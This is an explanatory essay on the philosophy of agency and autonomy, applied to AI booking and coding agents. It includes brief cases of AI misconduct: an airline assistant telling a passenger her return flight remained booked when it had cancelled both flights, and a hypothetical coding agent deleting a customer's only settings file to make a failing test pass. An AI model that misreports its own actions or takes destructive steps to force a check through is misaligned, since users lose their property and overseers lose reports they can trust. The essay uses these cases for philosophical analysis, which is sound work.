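# Agency as autonomous action, and how artificial agency differs from artificial knowledge

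## What is meant by agency, autonomy and artificial knowledge?

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing events or causing them. A person who walks to the station acts, but a person swept along the platform by a crowd does not. Rain that delays a train causes the delay without acting. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what more agency requires, mostly with human beings in mind. Artificial agency is agency in a built system. Artificial knowledge, a more modest thing, is information about the world that a built system holds and can use to answer questions, predict or infer. Knowledge in the full sense may require more.

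Suppose a traveller in Mumbai asks a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, which trains run to Pune on Friday evening. The model returns a list, which may be right or wrong, but the railway's bookings stay the same whether or not she uses it. Now suppose a developer gives the same model a browser and a payment card, and the traveller types that she has to be in Pune by ten. The model outputs a command to open the railway's website. A layer of ordinary program code around the model, called a scaffold, carries out the command, feeds the resulting page back to the model and calls it again. After dozens of these rounds, the system books her a seat and pays for it from her account. When the railway cancels the train that afternoon, the system finds the notice, books a later train and sends her a message about the change. Nobody has retrained the model,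 but the developer has widened the range of actions open to it, and so the effects it can have, which papers on AI call its affordances.

By autumn 2026, software could make such bookings, though not always smoothly. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Astra Can Now Handle IRCTC Booking?* describes a video in which a content creator asked GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to use the browser to book two seats from Mumbai to Rajkot. It found only waiting-list places, asked what to do next, and searched the following day's trains on request. The creator only had to pay. In *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) tried a harder task, booking a short-notice ticket to Pune. The railway's bot filter blocked the software 30 times. Once inside, the software scanned 34 trains, found no seats on the preferred one, and switched within 18 seconds to the fallback Kawale had named. A person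 again made the payment. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports a booking in which the software also paid, without access to the card number, after the customer had approved the flight and fare.

Delta Air Lines' in-app assistant at first mostly answered questions about flights and tracked bags, but in 2026 the airline let it cancel trips. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* describes the complaint of a passenger who wanted to cancel only her outbound flight. She was told in the chat that her return flight remained booked, but the refund record she posted shows both flights cancelled. The earlier version might also have given her false information, but she would still have had a seat home because it could not cancel trips.

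### Five systems for comparison

Other examples differ from the train-booking system in how much information they hold and how much they do with it. A thermostat registers one fact, the room's temperature, and responds to it all day by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it has warmed up. An encyclopaedia holds a vast amount of information but does nothing with it, since the reader does all the looking up and inferring. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of its building blocks. A chess program picks moves against an opponent; DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to do this at championship level by playing against itself. A coding agent receives a task, such as adding a login page, then reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

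Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting. They grant a motion-sensitive light switch only the barest form of agency. Coding agents have changed most quickly. According to Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, they are moving from suggesting code to writing, merging and deploying it, and in doing so they decide things like how long a new feature keeps users' data. The developer who approves the result may never have thought about the data.

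### Three senses of "agent"

Whether something is an agent depends first on who is using the word. Computer scientists define it broadly. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Under this definition, software can perceive keystrokes and act by displaying something on a screen. The chapter's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which follows one rule: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the same book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

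By that standard, the model that only answers the question about trains is already an agent, since it takes in text and displays text on a screen. Russell and Norvig would accept this, because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They note that a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators.

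Many who write about AI still want a dividing line between acting and informing. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) write that a network of agentic systems "acts, not merely informs". In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) sets at least three requirements: the system must measurably and lastingly alter its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning, and keep track of state between interactions. The train-booking system would pass this test, but a basic chatbot fails it. Bent nevertheless prefers "agenticness" to "agency" because of the latter's philosophical weight. The disagreement over terms has practical consequences. In the policy brief *Lost in Definition*, CSIS complains that industry is largely writing the definition and that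 inconsistent definitions undermine testing and oversight.

Philosophers also use the word in a very loose sense, in which anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal, and agents are nearly everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions this sense but sets it aside. In the usual, much narrower sense, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which is closely connected to acting for reasons, or doing something because of considerations that the agent takes to count in favour of it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional when one can ask "Why?" of it in the sense that calls for the agent's reasons. Someone who took the slow train can answer that the express was full, whereas someone who tripped on the platform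 can give only a cause. The most widely held theory adds that the reasons must work through mental states that cause the movement in the right way. Some philosophers think these conditions are too demanding for agency in general. They use the term minimal agency for the least a system must have to count as an agent, without reflection, language or moral responsibility, and some of them find it in bacteria.

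In the moral sense, an agent is somebody whom others can hold responsible. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes this as being open to praise and blame and answerable for what one has done, which takes more than having helped cause it. A dog that steals a sausage wants the sausage and goes after it, so most people would grant the dog some sort of agency, but they would expect its owner to answer for the theft. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, alter or end rights and duties through their actions, whether they meant to or not.

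A computer scientist would therefore call the train-booking system an agent without further argument. A philosopher would call it one only if it has intentions or reasons, or if agency does not require them. The passenger with no flight home complained to Delta, not to the software. Confusion starts when someone shows that a system is an agent in the computer scientist's sense and then talks as if it must also have intentions or be answerable for what it does. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the record of a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes this shift in public and sometimes scientific discourse, where writers move from "agent" in the engineering sense to a machine's "choices" and even "intentions".

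In everyday use, an agent is also someone who represents somebody else, as a travel agent does. *The word agent is ambiguous*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that this sense is in tension with the newer word "agentic". A representative is supposed to work only for the client and not pursue aims of her own, whereas people on that forum often use "agentic" to describe someone who is effective at putting values into practice, regardless of whose they are. A company that sells a booking agent is presumably promising that it will both represent the customer and act effectively.

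### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without outside intervention. Ranisch and Salloch adopt a similar definition for AI agents, the ability to function with little or no human intervention after deployment. This is operational autonomy, and the builder largely decides how much of it a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a design decision, separate from the system's capability, and defines five levels. The flight-booking software needed the customer's approval of the exact amount before it could pay. If a developer let it buy any ticket under a hundred dollars without asking, it would have more operational autonomy but the same capability.

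Self-government, by contrast, means acting on considerations and desires that are "not simply imposed externally" but are in some way part of one's authentic self, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Accounts of it commonly require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which many philosophers explain as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement means, since people have plenty of traits that are authentically theirs but that they don't approve of.

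Operational autonomy and self-government do not always go together. A smoker who wishes she did not want the next cigarette has complete operational autonomy, since nobody is supervising her, but in this one respect she does not govern herself. A trainee nurse who has to clear every step with a supervisor has hardly any operational autonomy on the ward, but she may still live by her own values. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, which discusses weapons that select their own targets, Battaglia (2026) argues that "autonomy" means something deeply different in machines and in persons. In machines it describes what a system can do in operation, while in persons it is a condition of moral agency, closely tied to giving reasons to others and answering for what one did. If that is right, running unsupervised, for however long, does not make a machine self-governing.

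Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in a further sense, different from both of these. In *Intelligent Agents*, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away in transit, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The beetle acts without supervision, but it lacks autonomy in this sense because it cannot learn that its plan has failed.

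### Words for minds and words for machines

A belief represents how things are, such as the traveller's belief that the Pune train leaves at ten past five. A desire represents how things are to be, such as her desire to be home by ten. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, because a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to match it. An intention is a settled commitment to do something, which the traveller has once she has decided on the ten past five train and stops looking at buses. Donald Davidson at first held that an intention was just a suitable desire combined with a suitable belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most philosophers of action now consider it a distinct state because of its role in long-term planning and in guiding action.

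"Goal-directed" is a more cautious term. It applies to anything disposed to bring about or maintain some state even when circumstances change, like a driver who reaches the station by another street when the usual one is closed. We can call a thermostat goal-directed in this sense without deciding whether it desires anything.

The vocabulary of machine learning describes what a system computes, without reference to any mind it may have. A predictor takes evidence and outputs probabilities or answers about what is the case, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. A policy is a rule or trained network that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. "If the sky is grey, take the umbrella" is a simple policy. A world model is information sufficient to predict what follows from each available action in each situation. Someone who has lived in a town for years has a world model of its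 streets, and can tell where a left turn at the church would take her without making it. Chai and Railton consider such a model useful for planning because it encodes how causes work in the world, which lets an agent try out its options before acting.

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that each come with the correct output, as a pupil learns vocabulary from cards with the translation on the back. In reinforcement learning, it trains on rewards that follow from its own outputs over a sequence of steps. AlphaZero learned chess this way, from games won and lost. Someone learning to ride a bicycle is in a similar position, because nobody supplies the correct angle of the handlebars at each moment, and the rider finds out from staying up or falling off that something in a series of small movements was right or wrong. Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call the learner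 "the agent". Bent reports the standard description, due to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, of an agent as something that senses the state of its environment, can take actions that affect it and has goals concerning it. This description specifies the learner's role in training, but not whether the learner has reasons, let alone whether it could be to blame.

These terms can also overlap. The language model in the train example began as a text predictor, and it can still count as one when its output goes to a reader. When the scaffold treats its output as a command to click, the same network acts as a policy.

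### Kind or degree, inside or outside

Researchers disagree about whether machines that act on their own differ in kind from machines that only hold and use knowledge, or only in degree. At the symposium that Facal records, the reinforcement-learning researcher Clémence Bergerot and the AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj both took agency to come in degrees. On such a view, the thermostat, the chess program, the booking system and the traveller herself may all lie on one or more scales, and the task is to find out where. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replied in effect that large language models have no place on such a scale, since they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested describing present AI as intelligence without agency. If these two philosophers are right, adding tools and hours of unsupervised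 work to a language model will never make it an agent.

A separate dispute is whether the difference lies inside the system or in how the system is connected to the world. Chai and Railton reserve the word "agent" for systems with an internal architecture capable of agency, which suggests that the difference is internal. But they also contrast an early chatbot, which only reacts to prompts, with an agent that checks film listings and buys a cinema ticket, and these differ partly because somebody has given the second system tools and a way to pay. Settling where the difference lies would not settle whether it is one of kind or degree. A difference in kind could lie wholly in the connections, if what counted was being able to change anything at all, and a difference of degree could lie wholly inside the system, in how far ahead it plans.

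A traveller locked in a room without a telephone cannot book anything, but we would still call her an agent. If the developer takes away the model's browser and payment card, it goes back to answering questions about trains, and it is much harder to tell whether it is an agent without tools or no longer an agent.

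## What makes something an action and not just an event?

Taking away the model's browser and payment card changes what it can bring about. Whether it ever acted, or only caused events, depends on what an action is. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the best-known version of this question in 1953. When someone raises her arm, her arm goes up. What is left if we subtract the second fact from the first? If somebody tickles her in her sleep, her arm may go up in just the same way, but she hasn't raised it.

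Descartes, Hobbes and Hume would have said that a movement is an action when it has the right sort of cause, such as a desire or an act of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, understanding the question this way already assumes that an action consists of simpler parts, a movement plus an extra ingredient. Several philosophers think that no combination of such parts will ever amount to an action.

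### Reasons as causes

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a person's reasons do not cause what she does. On their view, when we explain that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we make the movement intelligible without naming a cause. A. I. Melden added an argument from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. A person signals intentionally only if he wants or intends to signal, so Melden concluded that the wanting is not logically independent of the signalling and cannot cause it.

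Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that Melden had confused events with descriptions of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake with sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still two separate things, and the sun does cause the burn.

Davidson's own theory consists of two claims. The first is that we explain an action by finding a pair of attitudes: a desire, or some other favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. This pair rationalises his going, which means only that, from his point of view, there was some reason to go, even if he is wrong about the shop's opening hours or the haircut is a bad idea.

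The second claim is that the same pair causes the action. Suppose that Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson thought that only causation could explain why the haircut was the reason he went, while the soda was only a reason he had. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain this difference another way, which philosophers now call Davidson's Challenge.

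Some opponents of the causal theory identify the reason for which someone acted by considering what she would have done in other circumstances. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted of nothing, but not if it had been bad for her, then she ate it for her health. They hold that such facts depend on the purpose in her action, not on causal relations between her mental states. This test correctly identifies health rather than taste as her reason, but a causal theorist will ask what makes these facts about Mary true, if not something in her that would have stopped her from eating the asparagus had it been bad for her.

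Davidson also held that one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. A woman comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and, unknown to her, alerts a burglar. Davidson counted this as a single action. It is intentional as "turning on the light", because her desire and belief concern the light, and unintentional as "alerting the burglar", though she still did alert him. In a later essay, Davidson built a general test on this idea, by which an event is a person's action if and only if she did it intentionally under at least one description. If she empties her cup on purpose, thinking that it holds tea, and spills coffee, then spilling the coffee is her action. If the coffee spills because someone jogs her elbow, it is not her action, even though the result is the same.

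Later causal theorists added intention as a step before the movement. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will clean them, and still not go until she intends to. David Velleman called the resulting sequence "the standard story", in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

### Anscombe's question

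Anscombe set out her "Why?" test in *Intention* (1957), six years before Davidson's essay. Her best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is working a pump. He is working the pump to send poisoned water to a house, and he is sending the water to kill the people who live there. He believes their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer gives a wider description of the same activity, and together they show how he has arranged means and ends. If somebody asks why he is making the pump squeak and he replies that he hadn't noticed, he has no reason to give, and the squeaking is not intentional.

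Davidson could accept much of this, and he took from Anscombe the idea that one action can have several descriptions. But he placed the reason for an action in mental states that cause the movement. Anscombe thought the man's grasp of what he is doing, which she called practical knowledge, is part of what makes the pumping the action it is. Because she did not treat this knowledge as a separate occurrence beside the pumping, she would not have tried to do Wittgenstein's subtraction.

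Her test seems to favour creatures that can talk. Wong (2025) writes in *Interrogating artificial agency* that most philosophers of action accept some version of it, which requires the agent to be able to say, from the first-person point of view, why she did what she did. On this view, only human beings are genuine agents, because only they can reason in this way.

### The climber and the rope

Davidson himself gave the example that has been a problem for causal theories ever since. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of them. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the rope slips. His desire and belief rationalise letting go, and they caused his hands to let go, but he did not drop the man intentionally, and it seems that he did not do anything.

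In a related kind of case, the person does act, but the result comes about in a freakish way. A gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Most causal theorists deal with this case by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan, and the gunman planned to kill with a bullet. This requirement doesn't help with the climber, because there was no step between his wish and the movement of his hands for him to plan.

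The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several other proposed fixes. Myles Brand and Alfred Mele require the mental state to be the immediate cause of what follows. By this standard the climber does not act, because his panic comes in between. But signals along the spine also come in between whenever anyone moves a hand, so Brand and Mele need to explain where an action starts in a way that allows for these signals but still rules out the panic.

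Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop instead require sensitivity, meaning that the movement would have changed to match if the climber had wanted something slightly different or the circumstances had been different. A man letting go on purpose would have worked his fingers free if the rope had turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not have. This is probably the most natural repair, but it counts too many movements as actions. A surgeon might read the climber's intentions from a scan and stimulate his muscles to carry them out, whatever they are. The movements would be sensitive to what the climber intends, yet it would be doubtful whether he or the surgeon was making them. To exclude this case, one has to add that the control must be the climber's own, which is close to what the theory was supposed to explain.

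Markus Schlosser proposes that the mental state must cause the movement because of its content, in this case letting go. But that content is exactly what horrified the climber and made his hands unsteady, so Schlosser must also say which ways of responding to content count. Wayne Wu appeals to attention, which links the intention to the movement in normal action but not in deviant cases. Others appeal to the fine-grained intentions that steer our muscles. These proposals may well be right about people, but the more a theory relies on the details of human psychology, the less we can learn from it about a spider or a piece of software.

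Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and suggested that the causal theory states only what is necessary for action, not what is sufficient. Alvin Goldman thought that the rest was a job for science. The climber example shows that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it an action. It doesn't show that reasons aren't causes, since Larry's haircut still needs explaining. It also gives Anscombe's followers only limited support, because some philosophers argue that rival accounts have parallel problems.

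### Guidance, in spiders and people

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theorists should have looked at what the agent is doing during a movement instead of what came before it. He defined action as behaviour whose course is under an agent's guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and touch nothing, but she is still driving because she is ready to brake or steer if the car strays. A climber whose grip has started to slip, by contrast, is not guiding his hands, so their movement is not an action.

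The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set out Frankfurt's argument against explaining action by intention. A spider walking differs from a spider whose legs merely move, for example because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The same difference exists in people. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in spiders. If the difference is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either.

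One could doubt that spiders lack intentions, and the lecture slides *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* raise this doubt with the example of *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. The slides also quote Denis Buehler's answer that many animals control their behaviour flexibly without conceptual intentions, and that spiders very likely lack them. The premise that actions differ from mere events in the same way in spiders and people seems weaker. A causal theorist can reply that her theory covers intentional agency, which is one central kind, and that spiders have a simpler kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is open to any defender of the standard theory who does not claim to have explained agency as such.

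Guidance also raises a difficulty that Frankfurt saw. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns. These movements are guided, and for a purpose, but not by the person. Frankfurt said that the mechanism guiding them is not to be identified with the person. That seems true, but it doesn't explain what makes one system of correction hers and another merely something inside her. Causal theorists answer that the guidance is hers when her desire or intention both starts the movement and keeps adjusting it. This works well for the climber, but if guidance is nothing more than this, the spider's movements again fail to count as action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews more recent theories in Frankfurt's line, which do without mental causes, finds them all problematic and recommends going back to Anscombe.

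Tyler Burge's 2009 work on primitive agency gives an account of action under which the spider still acts. Physiologists separate actions from reflexes by where the control lies. A tap below the knee makes the leg kick without any help from the brain, while walking depends on central control. Burge extended this distinction to creatures with no brain. In the definition that Wong quotes, action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, and it must come from the organism's "central behavioral capacities, not purely from sub-systems". A single-celled paramecium meets this definition when it swims by coordinating the beating of thousands of tiny hairs. It needs no beliefs, desires or representation of a goal. The definition depends heavily on the word "central", though, and it is not obvious what the centre of a single cell would be, since it has no nervous system.

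### The missing agent

In 1992, Velleman raised a different objection to the standard story, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention and the intention causes a movement. These events happen inside the person, but she does not seem to do any of them. Velleman imagined a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had turned into a resolution to end the friendship weeks before, and that this resolution had made his replies harsher. Every step in the standard story took place, but the man feels that the resolution, rather than he himself, produced his words.

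Frankfurt had observed that people can disown their desires. Velleman concluded that no ordinary desire can stand in for the person, so he looked for one she cannot disown. He settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When this desire adds its force to one of her other motives, the action that follows is hers.

Mele objects that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On his view, the human agent is just the human being who acts. He suggests that "shrinking agent" would describe the problem better than "missing agent", because the man in the quarrel took part in it, though not at his best. This seems right for ordinary action. Velleman may have shown that the standard story leaves out what is best in human action, but the story was also meant to cover sulking and snapping at friends.

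Other philosophers take the complaint literally and count the agent herself as a cause. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth held that a person, rather than any event inside her, causes what she does. This view, called agent causation, easily explains why the climber did not act, since his panic caused his hands to open and he did not. But C. D. Broad pointed out a difficulty about timing. Suppose a woman raises her arm at noon. She exists both at five to twelve and at five past, so if she is the cause, and no change in her is, why did her arm go up at noon? If a defender of the view replies that she noticed the clock, the noticing is an event, and it begins to look like the cause. Davidson added that "she caused her action" adds no information to "she acted".

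Erasmus Mayr, a more recent defender of agent causation, replies that things as well as events cause changes throughout nature, so there is nothing mysterious about people doing so. He may be right, but acid is also a thing that causes change when it dissolves metal, so something other than agent causation must distinguish a person from acid.

### A coding agent deletes a file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login test that keeps failing. The agent's model outputs a short plan that describes a settings file as an outdated duplicate that is breaking the test. Then it outputs a command to delete the file. The scaffold runs the command, and the test passes. But the file held the only copy of a customer's settings. Did the system do something, or did a file just disappear, as it might have after a disk fault?

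Davidson would need to find a state in the model that works as a belief that the file is breaking the test, another that works as a favourable attitude to the test's passing, and evidence that these states caused the command. The written plan is not enough to show this, for the same reason that Larry's cream soda was not. The model may tend to delete files with names like this one because programmers usually did so in its training code, and the plan may be only the kind of text that tends to come before a deletion. An engineer could test this by altering the state that seems to be the belief and seeing whether the command changes. If the states exist and caused the command, the system intentionally removed a duplicate and, by the same deletion, unintentionally destroyed a customer's settings.

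Davidson wrote that we only move our bodies and that "the rest is up to nature". Similarly, the model only outputs text, and the scaffold does the rest, so it is easy to construct a software version of Davidson's climber example. Suppose the plan mentions the delete command only as something to avoid, but a bug makes the scaffold run any command that appears in a plan. The model's representation of the deletion has then caused the deletion, but nobody would say that the model chose it.

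A language model will readily answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but a second copy that deleted nothing could give the same explanation from the session log alone. Anscombe would need an answer that expresses the system's grasp of what it was doing while it was doing it. That grasp would have to show in the order of the steps, with the system reading in order to delete and deleting for the sake of the test.

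Frankfurt's account requires less. The system would have to guide the deletion, for example by looking for another way to remove the file if it is locked, or by putting it back if the test still fails afterwards. Coding agents routinely correct themselves like this, so there is guidance of some kind. It is unclear whether this is guidance by an agent or more like the mechanism that widens a pupil. The model and the scaffold make the corrections together, so one would also have to decide which of them, if either, is the agent. Burge would require the deletion to come from a centre that coordinates the system's parts. The model is a fair candidate because it directs the search tool, the editor and the test runner. But Burge's definition is about organisms, and extending it to the model would need an argument.

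For Velleman, the system would need a standing motive to act in accordance with reasons, one that it could not disown and that supported the deletion. It is hard to say what it would mean for a coding agent to disown a motive. A believer in agent causation would have to find a lasting thing that itself issued the command, beyond the computations that led up to it. The stored model is a poor candidate, since thousands of copies may be running at once, most of them on other people's projects. The same problem arises for the human developer, because a neuroscientist looking for such a thing in the developer's brain will also find only a series of events.

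### Sceptics and believers

Until recently, philosophers gave little systematic attention to whether machines can act. Wong finds two camps in the literature. Sceptics think that saying AI does things is a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains or that a volcano destroyed a village. Believers, including many AI researchers, simply assume that AI systems act. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig build their whole textbook on this premise without defending it. That complaint is a little harsh, because they offer the notion as a tool for analysis. Wong also notes that AI researchers are far more cautious about whether machines think or understand.

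Sceptics who give an argument usually say that acting requires reasons, that having reasons requires understanding, and that machines understand nothing. Burge's paramecium casts doubt on the first step, because if it acts without reasons, it doesn't need to understand anything to act. Luciano Floridi agrees that machines understand nothing but holds that they act anyway. In his view, recent AI is revolutionary because engineers have separated acting successfully from being intelligent.

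Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?* (2024), goes further and argues that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency. He draws on cybernetics, the mid-century science of control in animals and machines, whose founder Norbert Wiener gave the thermostat as an example of feedback. Striano wants his theory to include artificial entities of every sort. On this view, the coding agent did delete the file, but in the same basic sense that a thermostat heats a room, and a sceptic might feel that she concedes little by agreeing.

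The two camps also disagree about what it takes to have a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how someone who accepts the standard theory judges machines depends on when she thinks it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett says we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. If such predictions succeed, he sees no further question about whether the beliefs are really there, so on his view there is no obvious obstacle to artificial action. Realists require inner states with the right contents, and for them it is far from obvious that any machine has those. Two people could therefore agree with Davidson's whole account and still disagree about whether deleting the file was an action.

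Wong thinks philosophers have mostly been answering the wrong question for this purpose. They ask which of a person's movements are actions, and they can take it for granted that a healthy adult is an agent. With a machine, one first has to ask whether it can act at all. It isn't enough that an engineer can tell a deletion that resulted from a model's training from one that resulted from a faulty circuit, even though this contrast looks like the one between raising an arm and having it jerked upwards. A vending machine can also deliver a can normally or drop one because a spring has snapped, and nobody concludes from this that vending machines act.

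## How does knowing something differ from acting on it?

Many machines that nobody would call agents hold a great deal of information, so acting must require something more. Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* with two lists. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it.

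The shopper's list has the direction of fit of a desire or an intention, and the detective's has that of a belief. The words on a list don't determine which it has. Suppose the train-booking system has a file containing the line "17:10 to Pune, one seat", but it has booked the 18:10. The system should change the booking if the file is a plan, but change the file if it is a log. To find out which it is, one has to look at what the rest of the system does when the file and the booking disagree.

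### Why belief might never be enough

Hume held that reason alone never moves anybody to act. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) defends a modern version of this view. He argues that anyone who has a motive has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Beliefs have to fit the world instead, so a motive must include a desire, in a broad sense. Two people with the same belief can therefore act differently because they want different things. If both hear on a platform that the last train to Pune leaves in two minutes, one may run for it while the other, a railway enthusiast, writes the time in a notebook.

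Better information would not fix every failure to act. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith imagines someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, yet has no desire to buy that painting. His beliefs and his reasoning from them may both be sound, but he has failed to go from wanting an end to wanting the means to it.

The theory risks being true by definition. Hopes and wishes, like desires, are attitudes that the world is supposed to match, so Smith replaces "desire" with the wider term "pro-attitude" to include them. But lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if this term covered whatever gets a person to act, every action would trivially involve a pro-attitude.

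Smith also proposed a test to give the distinction more content. A belief tends to disappear when a person has a perception that contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give a counterexample for each. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure while looking at enormous black clouds. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but only until they start losing. Smith's test would wrongly classify Fred's belief as a desire and Sue's desire as a belief. The test could also require that the person accept the perception as accurate, since a driver who sees a puddle shimmering on a hot road has no tendency to doubt that the road is dry. But accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief, so the test would then use belief to explain what belief is.

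An engineer looking for goals inside a neural network would face the same difficulty. A state that persists despite contrary input might be a goal or a belief that resists evidence. The Humean theory could still be true, because we may understand belief and desire well enough without being able to define them. But Smith's test would not reliably detect desires in a machine.

### Beliefs about what is good

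Hume's opponents think that some beliefs, especially beliefs about what is good or right, can move people without a prior desire. Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action, but held that deliberation produces some of these desires and that a belief can motivate them. Smith replies that a belief may explain why a rational person acquires a desire, but it isn't her motive for acquiring it. Similarly, when someone infers a belief from two others, nobody calls those two her motives for the new belief.

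If some beliefs would give any rational being a new desire, a rational machine that learned enough might acquire goals nobody had given it. But if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't produce desires, a machine that started with no goals would still have none, however much it learned.

Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), examined the simplest version of the opposing view, on which a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He used decision theory, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and degrees of desire as numerical values. If C stands for how strongly she believes something and V for how much she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is:

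V(A) = C(A is good)

This has to remain true as she learns new things, but *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) sets out a simplified proof, which Lewis published in 1996, that it cannot.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. A woman thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will go to a school reunion and, independently, 60 per cent likely that going would be good. Her desire to go is therefore 0.6. A reliable friend then tells her that if she stays at home, she will have missed something good. Taken strictly, this rules out only the case in which she stays at home and going would have been bad. That case had a probability of 0.2, so her belief that going is good rises to 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. But in this version of decision theory, how desirable it is to go depends only on what things are like if she goes, and the friend has ruled out none of the cases in which she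 goes. Her desire therefore stays at 0.6 and no longer equals her belief that going is good.

Lewis said that he was defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent", and even that opponent has possible replies. Hájek and Pettit suggest that what counts as good may depend partly on the person's own state of mind. "Going is good" would then be a different claim before and after the friend speaks, but the proof assumes that it stays the same. Lewis thought this reply too easy, because nothing would then make "going is good" a claim about objective goodness. Byrne and Hájek (1997) argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that the opponent could adopt a causal version of decision theory, or say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) rejects the proof because one of its assumptions is false by Lewis's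 own principles. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only a fixed correspondence between desire and belief in goodness, so people may still come to want things because they have learned that those things are good.

### Knowing how to do something

So far, knowledge has meant having true information. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) thought this definition leaves out a large part of knowledge. He compared people who use concepts well but can't explain them to people who know their way around their own parish but can't draw or read a map of it. He also argued that no set of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one.

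Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, one first had to consider some truth about how to do it. People can also consider truths intelligently or stupidly, so one would first have to consider another truth about how to do that, and so on forever. Since people do act intelligently, he concluded that knowing how is not a form of knowing that.

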